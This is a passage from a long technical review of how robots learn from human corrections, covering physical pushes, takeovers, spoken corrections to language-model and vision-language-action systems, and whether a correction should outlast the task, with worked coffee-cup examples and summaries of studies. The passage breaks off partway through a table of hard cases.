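We can compare these readings by adding a third feature to the coffee example, the cup's height above the table. Height matters because a cup dropped from higher up makes more mess. Suppose the person's true weights are −1 on length, −2 on closeness to the laptop and −0.5 on height.

| Path | Length | Closeness | Height | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct route** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.65 |
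| **Rescue** | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −2.05 |
| **Detour from the start** | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.45 |

If the robot assumes the rescue is ideal, the rescue must score at least as high as every other path, including the detour. It doesn't under the person's true weights, so the robot has to find other weights. If it keeps the weights on length and closeness, it needs a height weight of at least +1, which makes lifting a cup good in itself. With a height weight of +1, a low route across an empty table with length 1.0 and height 0.1 scores −0.9, and a raised route with length 1.2 and height 0.5 scores −0.7. The robot therefore over-generalizes the rescue and carries the coffee high across the table the next morning, even though no laptop is there.

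If the rescue only has to score higher than the direct route it replaced, the person's true weights satisfy this condition, and the robot has no reason to start rewarding height.

If the rescue is a recovery, the robot should compare it only with other paths that start where the person took hold of the arm. The detour was no longer available from there, so lifting the cup may have been the best option left. The robot should do the same if it ends up there again, but it learns little about which route to choose from the start, except to avoid that position.

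The update rule of Losey and colleagues assumes only that a correction is better than the robot's original motion, not that it is the best possible, but it still updates the weight of every feature the correction changed. With α = 0.5 and a starting weight of 0, one rescue raises the weight on height by 0.2, which is too little to change the robot's route across an empty table. Three identical rescues would be enough to change it.

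### Swerving cars and slow rescues

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mistake in a one-tenth-scale car. A supervisor let the car drive itself, took over when it was about to hit something, and then gave back control. One existing method trained the car only on the stretches the supervisor drove, most of which showed the car swerving away from trouble. The car learned to take a right turn without collisions, but it weaved, and its steering was 1.9 times as jerky as in human demonstrations.

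Spencer and colleagues also give a counterexample in which a robot copies every recovery perfectly but is still bad at avoiding situations that require one. Their method also learned from the stretches without interventions, and its steering was only 1.2 times as jerky as in the demonstrations. The supervisor had to drive somewhat more, 311 samples against 223, before the collisions stopped.

When people take over from a robot, their actions are often far from the best available. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated arm in three tasks and controlled it for about 40,000 time steps in total. The researchers judged each step using a separately trained reference policy. On average, people's actions during interventions implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. In 30.1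 percent of interventions, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

Even the weaker assumption, that a correction is better than what the robot was doing, failed fairly often. Across participants, the person's action beat the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. This test is harsh, though, because it measures only speed to the goal and relies on one machine-trained method of getting there. Someone who lines up a grasp from the other side may look slow by this measure. The results also come from tasks with a clear finish, so they don't show how often people are wrong about where they want a cup to go.

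### From one moved point to a whole path

A person may correct only one point of a path, and the robot then has to guess the rest before it can compare anything. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, treated this as a problem of finding the smallest change. Among all paths that keep the same start and goal and pass through the moved point, the robot picks the one that minimizes

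(ξ̄ − ξ)ᵀ A (ξ̄ − ξ)

where ξ is the planned path and ξ̄ is the intended trajectory. The matrix A defines what counts as a small change, as it does when a robot bends its path in response to a force.

In the earlier five-point example, the middle point moved by 10 cm. Depending on A, its neighbors moved by 5 cm or not at all. Jain and colleagues in effect assumed that the neighbors do not move. Zhang and Dragan also tried a bell curve whose width the designer can set. With a width of half a step, the neighbors move by 1.4 cm.

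Choosing how widely to spread a correction along the path means assuming how much of the path the person objects to. Suppose the person corrects the middle point because it was above a laptop, and a vase stands beside the point before it. Spreading the change widely moves the path 5 cm closer to the vase, and the robot learns that approaching vases is fine. In simulations, wide spreading worked better in simple scenes and narrow spreading worked better in cluttered ones.

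Zhang and Dragan then asked 26 students to teach a seven-joint arm to keep a cup low, over the table, and away from a laptop. Each student gave up to five corrections with each of two methods. The first moved only the corrected point on the path, and the second also moved the neighboring points. Students said the second method's path better matched what they had in mind (p < 0.0001). The second method also led to a more accurate objective overall, though the advantage was clear in only one of the two scenes. The researchers had shown every student the best path beforehand, so the path students had in mind was partly the one they had just seen.

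The researchers told half the groups to correct the robot where its path was furthest from the best one, and let the others choose where to correct it. Those who chose for themselves taught the robot better (p = 0.04), although they rated their corrections as less effective. People may have a useful sense of where to step in, but this comparison was between different people in small groups.

The size of a correction can mislead the robot as well. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) proposes using only the correction's direction. In its simulations, methods that also used the size sometimes settled on the wrong weights, possibly because they handled large corrections near the desired path poorly. Using direction alone assumes less about the person, who has to know which way is better but not how far to go.

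### What the moment of intervention adds

The timing of a person's intervention can also be informative, even if the motion that follows is clumsy. *RLIF* (2023) points out that someone may recognize that a robot is acting badly without being able to do the task well themselves. The robot could then learn more from when the person stepped in than from what they did next.

To use the timing, the robot needs a model of why people step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

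P(intervene) = F(Q(person's action) − expected Q(robot's action) − c)

As before, Q is the total reward that follows an action, c is the effort of stepping in, and F is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If Q is 2 units higher for the person's action than for the robot's expected action and c is 1, the probability that the person steps in is F(2 − 1), or 84 percent. If Q is the same for both actions, the probability is F(−1), or 16 percent. People are also more likely to step in when the stakes are higher. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of an arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, where a glass jar makes people more likely to step in than a plastic one.

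The method trains one neural network to choose the robot's actions and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do. In four simulated tasks, it matched or beat every method in the comparison. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to the formula the method assumes, so these tests show that the method works when the formula is right, but don't show whether people follow it.

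Two later studies suggest that people respond to more than the current moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's current action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't, but people tended to take over after the robot had stalled or slipped back over the preceding steps. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, 120 people corrected a robot arm that they believed was learning. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald predicted these interventions better from seven features of the arm's motion over time, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal, than from a single measure of how efficient the motion was.

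They then tested whether timing helps a robot work out where the person wants an object to go. The arm in this study placed blocks in matching holes, sometimes aiming slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong color. Adding timing improved the robot's estimate of the goal when it otherwise had only the point where the person grasped it and the direction they first moved. Timing no longer helped when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path, because by then people were grasping the arm close to the goal. It also didn't help once the robot was given the point where the person let go.

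The main benefit of using timing is therefore speed. The robot can guess the goal at the start of a correction, before the person has finished showing it.

### Comparing moments before and after

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same 120 people to build a method that assumes a correction shows better behavior, but not necessarily the best. They turned each correction into pairs of behaviors, one preferred to the other, and trained a neural network to give the preferred one a higher value.

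Pairs from after the intervention compare the corrected path with the one the robot was about to follow, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. Pairs from before the intervention compare moments of the robot's own motion. Under one assumption, the value of that motion falls steadily until the person steps in, so each moment is better than the one after it. Under another, the value rises to a peak and then drops, as when an arm sets off well and then drifts off course.

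Nobody can observe what a person values, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In goal inference, the robot estimates where the object should go, and the score measures the mismatch between its estimate and the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match. In correction forecasting, the robot predicts how many seconds remain before the person intervenes. The table gives results from the runs the researchers used to choose their settings.

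| Source of the pairs | Mismatch in goal inference | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| **After: whole paths** | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| **After: 30 matched points** | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| **Before: steady fall** | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| **Before: peak, then drop** | 0.239 | 1.109 |

People's actions after taking over are therefore the best evidence of where they want the object, while the robot's actions beforehand best predict when they will step in. The network also made a large difference. The best mismatch score was 1.574 when the researchers replaced it with a weighted sum of features.

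The researchers then combined the matched points with the steady fall, keeping a separate value for each. The combination did significantly better on both tests (p < 0.001) than a version of MILE that they had adapted to learn values instead of a policy. It also held up on people whose corrections it had not seen in training, while the MILE version became worse at inferring their goals. The combination's advantage over either part alone is that it can do both jobs. It was not significantly better than the matched points at goal inference, or than the steady fall at forecasting.

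These tests do not show that a robot would behave better. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control an arm, and the training for goal inference used the true goals. The forecasts covered only trips on which a person intervened, so the robot had to predict when a correction would come but not whether one would. The MILE version was an adaptation, so its results are weaker evidence about the original method.

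### Robots without an explicit objective

Many recent robots have no list of objective weights to update. They run a policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into the next movement. Any preference for staying away from laptops is spread across the network's parameters, so updating the objective means changing the policy until the robot behaves as if it had a different objective. An intervention overrides the policy immediately, but changes it only if the correction is later used in training.

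The simplest approach is to train the policy to copy what the person did. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes an early system that gave interventions extra weight in training, based on the observation that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, the difficult parts of a task, and hand back control afterwards. As with the weaving car, the policy may copy recoveries as if they were ideal.

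Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, add corrections to the training data but value them by whether they lead to success. While an operator holds down a button, the policy pauses and the arm follows the operator's hand, under the same speed and acceleration limits as the policy. The correction then goes into two stores, one for human demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience, and training draws equally from both. Through reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose actions that lead to reward, which comes from a classifier that recognizes a finished task.

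The final policies succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts on four insertion tasks, such as fitting a memory module into a computer. Guiding the arm by hand required 34 to 64 percent fewer interventions during training than steering it with a handheld device. One trained operator made all the corrections, and the researchers repeated only one of the tasks.

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, keep corrections out of that training data. Their system, Adaptive Residual Correction, leaves the original policy unchanged and learns small adjustments to add to it. It uses 8 to 10 corrected runs per task to learn when the robot should adjust, from the moments just before each correction, and in which directions, from the corrections themselves. The arm has seven joints, but two or three directions of joint movement covered at least 96 percent of the squared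 size of people's corrections. Within these limits on timing and direction, the robot tries adjustments on its own and keeps those that lead to success.

In 36 trials across three precise placement tasks, this raised the success rate from 33.3 to 75.0 percent. A version that directly imitated the corrections succeeded in 11 trials, one fewer than the unmodified policy. That version could also adjust all seven joints freely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. When the researchers restricted an imitating version to the same limited set of directions, its adjustments were 3.7 times as large, but they did not report its success rate.

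Teegavarapu and colleagues take a position between treating a correction as the best behavior and treating it as only a better one. Their robot gets a small bonus for actions that a person took during an intervention, so it explores similar actions, and the bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. The bonus must not spread to the moments before the intervention, or the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that made the person step in. The method completed a coffee-bean pouring task on a two-armed robot in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

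In all three of these 2026 designs, corrections change how the robot pursues success but not what counts as success. This suits inserting a memory module, which is either in its slot or not. It would work less well for carrying coffee past a laptop. If the reward depends only on whether the cup arrives, training may still favor the shorter route over the keyboard, even after a person has steered the arm around the laptop many times.

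The delay between correction and training also affects the person. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people judge what a robot has learned by watching how its behavior changes. They can see how the robot interpreted each correction if it updates after every one, but if it trains on a batch later, they may not be able to tell which corrections changed its behavior.

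### Whether silence is approval

Most of the time, nobody is correcting the robot. Spencer and colleagues take the lack of correction as evidence that the robot's behavior is "good enough", which is a weaker claim than calling it ideal. When the supervisor took over their car, they labeled the last 15 steps before the takeover, about three meters of driving, as bad and everything earlier as good enough. The car then learned a score that had to put good-enough driving on one side of a threshold and bad driving on the other. Adding these labels to the recoveries made the steering smoother in their experiment.

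Spencer and colleagues instructed their supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible. In simulation, they varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. A very passive supervisor intervened so rarely that the car failed to learn, while a very active one had to do far more of the driving. In a separate racing game, the simulated supervisor gave different scores to situations that looked alike, so it sometimes rated bad driving as acceptable, and the car's performance plateaued at a lower level. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect.

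Silence is also weak evidence that a robot's route is right if the person may not be watching. Suppose the route has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and an attentive person would intervene 80 percent of the time if it is wrong and 10 percent of the time if it is right. If an attentive person does nothing, the chance that the route is wrong falls to 9 percent. If the person is cooking and has only a one-in-four chance of watching, it falls only to 26 percent. In the MILE formula, a high effort of intervening has much the same effect, because someone who finds the arm hard to move will put up with a worse route.

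Even attentive people often wait to correct a robot. In the block-placing study, many participants stepped in only near the end of the robot's path. Labeling all but the last few moments before a correction as good enough would therefore mean accepting much of the motion that led to the problem. In earlier work with the same participants, Wang and colleagues also found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

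A correction can change what a person's later silence means. The 2023 review notes that people may assume a robot won't make the same mistake twice. Someone who has just steered the coffee away from the laptop may therefore stop watching on the next trip, and a robot that counts silence as approval would treat their inattention as evidence that it had learned the right lesson.

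## Spoken corrections to robots

A person who objects to the route a robot arm takes with a cup of coffee can say so instead of moving the arm by hand. But if they say only "Not like that," the robot learns that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is the route, the cup's height, its tilt or the arm's speed. The robot must also work out what to do instead and whether the objection will still apply tomorrow.

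### What "not like that" leaves open

A push shows the robot a motion that the person prefers. A person who says "Not like that" rejects the planned trajectory without offering another, so the robot has no second trajectory whose features it can compare with the first. If the robot thinks the route, the height and the speed are equally likely to be the problem, and the person would be equally likely to say "Not like that" about any of them, each still has a probability of one in three after the person speaks. The timing may help more than the words. If the person speaks just as the cup reaches the keyboard, the route becomes the most likely problem.

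More specific corrections still leave gaps, though in different places.

| Correction | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **"Not like that"** | Something about the motion is wrong. | Which aspect, what to do instead, and for how long |
| **"To the right"** | Which way to move now | Whose right, how far, why, and when the arm may return |
| **"Stay away from the laptop"** | Which object matters, and that closeness to it is bad | How far away, whether other laptops count, and whether the rule outlasts this trip |
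| **"Never carry coffee over electronics"** | The drink, the class of objects, and that the rule lasts | Whether tea or a cup with a lid counts, and whether passing beside a laptop is fine |

The correction "to the right" is the easiest to carry out but gives the robot almost nothing to use on the next trip. A general rule about electronics applies to many future trips, though a robot about to pass over a laptop must still work out which way to turn.

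Even simple directions depend on context. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, found that some people who told a robot to "rotate" or "tilt" meant the direction from their own point of view, while others meant it from the robot's. Zha and colleagues observed that people tended to give directions relative to the object the robot was handling. When the robot was opening a drawer, "move forward a bit" meant towards the drawer.

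### Steering the current motion

Cui and colleagues' system, LILAC, used speech only to steer the motion under way. The person moves the robot's hand with a two-axis joystick, and their words change what the joystick does:

a = B · z

Here z is the joystick's position (two numbers), a is the hand's movement (three numbers for position and three for rotation), and B is a table of six rows and two columns that converts z into a. A neural network calculates B from the latest utterance and, where necessary, from the positions of the robot and the objects.

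Suppose a person has told the robot to put a book on a shelf, and the first column of B is (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0). Pushing the joystick along its first axis moves the book sideways and up. The book arrives at the wrong angle, so the person says "tilt down a little bit". The first column becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the same joystick movement now tilts the book.

LILAC keeps corrections in a stack. Each new one goes on top, and the person presses a button to remove it once the robot has carried it out. The joystick then works as it did before the correction. If the correction changed the angle of a book, the book stays at that angle, but the network doesn't change and the next task starts with an empty stack. LILAC doesn't need to estimate how long a correction should last, because the person ends it by hand.

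Twelve university students each tried three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer by a small knob. They used three systems: LILAC, a version of its joystick control without corrections, and a robot that imitated demonstrations on its own. With LILAC, they were significantly more likely to grasp the object, move it to the right place and finish the task. They also preferred LILAC on six of seven survey questions. The imitating robot was a weak comparison, since 50 full demonstrations across five tasks is very little training for a robot that works alone.

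Some participants used corrections for most of the task and moved the hand one axis at a time, which is slow. LILAC processed each utterance separately from earlier ones, so it could not handle "undo that" or "no, the other way".

### Adding a term to the planner's cost

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, used language to change the function that a robot's planner minimizes. Their robot works with costs instead of rewards:

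total cost = task cost + base cost + language cost

The task cost draws the arm towards its goal, and the base cost keeps it away from collisions and its joint limits. A neural network produces the language cost from the person's sentence, an image of the scene and the robot's position, giving every position in the scene a cost.

The network also produces a mask that shows where this cost applies. For a constraint, such as "stay away from the laptop", the mask covers the whole scene, and the robot adds the new cost to the others. For a subgoal, such as "go to the left of the laptop", the mask covers only a path to that spot. The robot turns off the task cost, moves toward the spot, and turns the task cost back on when it gets close enough.

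A constraint therefore updates the objective, while a subgoal only overrides the current plan. A subgoal is useful when the robot's objective is right but its planner is stuck, a case that the rule for pushes handles badly. The subgoal gets the arm moving again without changing the objective.

The person doesn't say how far the arm should stay from an object, so the designers had to decide. In the training data, the penalty for being near an object was minus the distance to its center, before rescaling. Under this formula, 40 cm away is always better than 30 cm, and only the need to reach the goal limits how far away the arm stays.

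Sharma and colleagues write that the system adds constraints "permanently", but their published procedure starts with an empty list of constraints and runs until the task is done. A constraint therefore lasts for the rest of the task, while a subgoal ends when the arm reaches it. Neither would affect a later task unless an engineer carried the list over.

In simulated scenes with two objects, the planner failed on 6.4 percent of trips. One spoken correction rescued 81 percent of those trips, and allowing a second raised this to 93 percent. Success over all trips rose from 94 percent to 98 and then 99 percent. The failures occurred because the planner searched only locally and got stuck, so these figures measure how well spoken corrections can free a stuck arm and give little evidence about whether the robot can learn a person's preferences.

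A separate test, in which the robot had only the words to rely on, is more relevant to preferences. Instructions to "stay away" succeeded 95 percent of the time and instructions to change speed 100 percent, but "left of" succeeded only 45 percent of the time and "behind" 20 percent. On a real arm, the system handled 17 of 20 unfamiliar phrasings, but only 4 of 10 instructions that named objects missing from its training. When a scene contained two objects of the same kind, it produced paths to both, so a person could not have singled out one of two laptops on a table.

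### Turning words into training data

A robot that runs a neural-network policy has no list of costs to extend. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, a system that turns corrections into training examples for such a policy. A person stops the robot and types what it should have done. The language model GPT-4 receives the correction, the positions of the robot and the object, and a list of simple movements such as "20 units left", and picks the movement that best fits the correction. Because people take a second or two to react to a mistake, OLAF adds that movement to what the robot did in the moments before the stop. It then retrains the policy on the edited recording and the older data.

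After retraining, the robot keeps the changed policy and no longer needs the spoken correction. Liu and colleagues chose retraining over storing the words because "Move to the left" is right only while the goal is on the left. Retraining links the movement to what the cameras saw at the time, so the policy can learn to move towards the goal wherever it is.

OLAF was tested on four simulated tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, and the last column is the mean of the other four.

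| Training | Placing a can | Threading | Placing a square nut | Coffee machine | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The robot copies its own attempts** | 73.6 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| **GPT-4 edits them without the person's words** | 81.3 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| **With a short correction** | 82.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 57.4 |
| **With a detailed correction** | 84.6 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 63.8 |

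OLAF achieved more than half of its average gain without verbal corrections, mostly on the coffee-machine task. It could identify which moments to edit from when the person stopped the robot, and GPT-4 could often choose a better movement based on the task and the scene. Verbal corrections helped most in the threading and nut tasks, and only when they were detailed.

On a real arm, OLAF raised success from 35.3 to 73.5 percent on one task and from 52.9 to 70.6 percent on another. A person also took over and steered the arm in those tests, and each figure comes from one training run and 34 attempts. In simulation, adding OLAF to the best existing method for learning from such takeovers did not improve success on any task by two percentage points or more. Spoken corrections may therefore help most when nobody can take over the robot.

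*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses spoken corrections both to override a robot's current instruction and to train it later. The robot has a high-level policy that issues short instructions, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy that turns each instruction into movement. When a person speaks, their words temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction. The robot also records the words with its camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on these recordings so that it issues the same instruction in similar scenes.

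"Yell At Your Robot" tested spoken corrections on three two-armed tasks: packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate. Live corrections raised the success rate at different stages of the tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot working alone did 15 to 45 points better than before. It had begun to correct itself, for example by telling itself to open the gripper wider before trying again. Each figure is based on 20 trials, but the corrections came from people with no background in computer science or robotics, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary users.

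These corrections were mostly about skill, and a better way to grasp a sponge helps every user. But the same procedure could over-generalize personal preferences. Shi and colleagues also let users make requests like "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag". Each training example pairs a scene with an instruction and does not record who gave the instruction or how long it should apply. If such a request entered the training data, the robot could start adding extra M&M's for other people too.

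### Keeping the lesson as text

A robot can also store what it learned as text and decide later when to use it. In Zha and colleagues' system, DROC, a language model classifies each correction as concerning either the plan or a skill. DROC then saves lessons that can include a preference ("The user prefer milk to coke"), one of the robot's limits, a fact about the scene, or a number such as how far to pull a drawer.

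DROC keeps these entries after the task ends, and how it retrieves them determines when they apply. It can always use preferences and facts about the robot. For knowledge tied to an object, a language model first finds similar tasks, and DROC then compares images of the objects. A grip that suits a drawer with a knob may not suit one with a horizontal handle, even if the instruction is the same.

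DROC was tested against a version that saved and reused whole plans. On new tasks where an earlier preference applied, DROC needed an average of 0.5 corrections and the other version needed 1. Where an earlier fact about the scene applied, the averages were 0.5 and 1.5. Each scenario had only three trials, and in the tests of individual skills, three of the researchers acted as the users. The researchers also chose the new tasks so that the stored knowledge would apply, so the results are better evidence about under-generalization than about over-generalization. One stored fact, "White shelf is full", would stop being true if someone took a book off the shelf.

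*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system with a simpler approach to retrieval. A language model writes a program for each task. When the program fails, a person explains what to change, as in "grasp the cup from the top". The model rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a short rule or piece of code. It reads every saved lesson before writing the next program.

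On eight tasks with a real robot arm, ARCHITECT succeeded in an average of 81 percent of attempts after up to five corrections from an expert, compared with 38 percent when another model wrote the corrections. Six participants then corrected the robot on one task, such as standing a cup upright, and moved on to a similar task with a box. With the lessons from the first task, the robot needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial on the second, compared with 4.67 without them (p = 0.036). Three of the six participants did not have to correct it at all when it had those lessons.

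ARCHITECT reads every lesson, so it can't miss one because of a failed search. But the model must itself filter out the lessons that don't apply. The test used two similar tasks, so it could show that lessons transferred but not that the model ignored them when it should.

### Turning pushes into words

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Yell at Your Robot*, argued that when a robot runs on a language model, people should correct it by pushing it. They described pushes as immediate, unambiguous and robust, and spoken instructions as slow, incomplete and prone to error. In their example, a person and a robot are carrying a pot together. The robot heads for the cutting board, but the person wants the pot on the stove and pulls it that way.

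A language model chooses the robot's action from a list, such as "move" plus "on the stove", and the controller turns the choice into a target for the robot's hand. If a person pulls the hand off course, the controller lowers its confidence in the target and makes the arm less stiff. It then estimates a new target from the hand's movement, giving extra weight to places where a listed action would end. Once the movement fits one of these targets, the system adds the closest listed action to the interaction history, which the language model reads before choosing the next action.

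The push is therefore recorded as a line of text stating which action the person preferred. To test whether the model used that line, the researchers described the same situation to the model again and checked whether it chose the corrected action.

| Steps since the correction | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the corrected action** | 100% | 85% | 85% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the drop from 85 to 80 percent is a difference of one trial. The test used only text, and the demonstration with a real arm used virtual objects. Zhang and colleagues did not compare pushes with speech, so their case for pushing is based on argument rather than experiment.

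A push is faster than a sentence and shows where the pot should go, but it is "unambiguous" only if the person wants one of the listed actions. If a host moves the arm away from a guest's elbow, the system could record the closest listed action, perhaps "move in the sink", as what the host wanted. The test would not reveal this problem, because repeating the correction in the same situation counts as a success.

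### Correcting vision-language-action models

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A person can give a VLA a new instruction at any time, but it may not respond correctly to a remark like "that's not trash".

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter et al., 2025) adds a second model that gives simple commands to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The second model uses the current scene and the person's request to choose a command every second, and immediately when the person speaks. When a robot clearing a table picked up a bowl and the user said "that's not trash", it put the bowl back down. In tests on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, the second model's commands matched what the person wanted over 40 percent more often on average than those of GPT-4o in the same role. A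 VLA working alone did not respond to remarks made during the task.

After a remark such as "leave it alone", the user can signal that the robot may return to its earlier command, so the person decides when the correction ends, as with LILAC. Shi and colleagues do not describe any memory that would keep "that's not trash" for the next meal.

Some VLAs from 2026 have a memory, mainly to keep their place in a long task. *MEM* (2026) describes a robot that writes itself notes such as "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter." The robot is trained to shorten or delete notes when appropriate. The summaries in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cover completed steps, the current state and what the robot intends to do next. A robot could include a correction in such notes, but they are designed to help it finish the present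 task, not to record what a person wants in general.

In other recent systems, the corrections come from a model instead of a person. In an example from *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), someone takes a green block back out of a blue bin. On its own, the VLA then puts the block in an orange bin. When a second model rewords its instructions as the scene changes, the VLA receives "Put the green block in the blue bin" and does so. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a VLA with a built-in override, a separate branch for corrections that stays off during normal operation while the robot keeps its full task instruction.

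All of this assumes that a VLA acts on the content of a correction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested five VLAs on instructions about how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. They repeated failed simulation runs in three ways: with a new random seed, with a correction, or with a correction whose content they had reversed, so that "left" became "right". The table shows the percentage of failed runs that then succeeded.

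| | New random seed | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three general VLAs** | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| **Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better** | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The comparison with a new seed is somewhat biased against the corrections, because the corrected runs kept the seed that had already failed. The comparison with reversed corrections doesn't have this problem, and it showed no statistically significant difference for any of the five models. A language model wrote the corrections, but 44 of the 50 that the researchers checked matched what had gone wrong.

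Park and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the training data, which usually pairs a whole recording with one instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate". They retrained the models with descriptions of each stage of the movement. In about 84 percent of cases, the robots then moved in the direction the correction specified, compared with about 53 percent for models without this training. Chance was 50 percent. The retraining did not consistently help the robots finish the task, and the improvement did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of instruction. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the robot was instructed to approach from the other side. In every run where the robot picked up the carrot and finished the task, it had passed over the barrier.

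Hi Robot's better results are consistent with this, because its corrections were mostly about which objects to handle, and its second model translated them into the kind of command the VLA had learned to follow. But "don't go over the laptop" is about how to deliver the coffee, so it is closer to the instructions the five VLAs ignored. Park and colleagues used one simulated arm and short tasks, so other robots may do better.

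### Whether "always" and "just this once" settle the scope

Speech appears to offer an obvious way to specify the scope of a correction, because a person can say "always" or "just this once", which a push can't convey. When people do say such things, they remove one of the robot's main uncertainties, which is whether to change anything after the current trip.

Words like "always" and "just this once" specify only how long a correction lasts. "Always keep coffee away from the laptop" still applies tomorrow, but the robot has to decide whether the rule includes phones or cups with lids. The robot also needs a way to act on these words. LILAC matches each utterance to the most similar one from its training, so adding "always" would not change how long the correction lasts. OLAF would retrain the policy even if the person had typed "just this once", unless someone removed that example from the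 training data.

How much the words help also depends on how often people say them. The studies above measured whether robots finished their tasks and how many corrections they needed, but not how often people said how long a correction should last. Most of the corrections they quote, such as "tilt down a little bit" and "leave it alone", don't specify a duration, but researchers picked these as illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how common such words are.

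If people usually don't say how long a correction should last, the robot has to interpret the omission. Suppose half of all corrections are meant to last. If people state the duration one time in five for both lasting and temporary corrections, an omission leaves the chance that a correction is lasting at 50 percent. But if they say "always" for 60 percent of lasting corrections and "just this once" for only 10 percent of temporary ones, the chance falls to 31 percent when they say neither. A robot would have to know its user's habits to tell which case applies.

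People can also convey scope by giving a reason. One test request for Hi Robot was for a vegetarian sandwich and included "I'm allergic to pickles". The allergy will still matter at the next meal, even though the person didn't say "always". A host who says "mind her elbow" implies that the correction should end when the guest moves. To use the reason later, the robot has to store it with the correction. A stored note can include the reason, but OLAF's edited movements can't.

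## When a correction should outlast the task

Suppose a robot has learned from a push to carry coffee around a laptop. Once the cup is on the table, the robot could discard the new weight in its objective, use it again after someone moves the laptop, keep it for tomorrow, or apply it when working for someone else. A correction that was right for the original task can be wrong in any of these later situations.

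Losey and colleagues' method covers learning within a task. It holds the person's weights, θ, constant during the task, so the robot can add up the evidence from every push. But Losey and colleagues accept that θ can change from day to day. If it does, yesterday's pushes are weaker evidence about today's θ, and the model doesn't specify how much weaker.

### Weighing a repeated correction against a mistaken rule

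A simple illustration, with made-up numbers, shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance that the person meant the correction to last, r the cost of repeating it if the robot forgets, and h the harm if the robot wrongly keeps applying it. Forgetting has an expected cost of p · r, and keeping has an expected cost of (1 − p) · h. The robot should therefore keep the correction when

p > h / (r + h)

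Suppose repeating the correction takes one push, so r = 1. If a mistaken rule is equally bad (h = 1), the robot should keep the correction when p is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.9 if h is 9 and to 0.99 if h is 99.

The value of r includes any damage that occurs before the person can step in. If someone with a nut allergy tells a robot not to serve nuts, forgetting the correction could do far more harm than serving an unnecessary nut-free meal. With r = 99 and h = 1, the threshold is 0.01, so the robot should keep the correction even if it was probably temporary.

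The robot can also ask whether to keep the correction, but asking bothers the person by an amount q. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when q is below the smaller of p · r and (1 − p) · h. With p = 0.8, r = 1 and h = 9, the expected loss is 0.8 from forgetting the correction and 1.8 from keeping it, so asking is worthwhile if q is below 0.8. Asking is never worthwhile if it bothers the person more than repeating the correction would.

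If a robot forgets a correction, the person may repeat it, which gives the robot another chance to decide and evidence that the correction was meant to last. Suppose p, the probability that the person meant it to last, starts at 0.5. The person would push again on the next trip 80 percent of the time if they meant the correction to last and 10 percent of the time if they didn't. A second push raises p to 0.89 and a third raises it to 0.98. With h = 9, the robot would keep the correction after the third push.

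### Five hard cases

The table applies the rule to some harder cases. The values are again invented, with one push as the unit of loss, and p is the chance that the correction still holds in each case.

| Situation | p | r | h | Threshold | Decision | Asking must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guest's elbow, the next morning** | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Forget | 0.05 |
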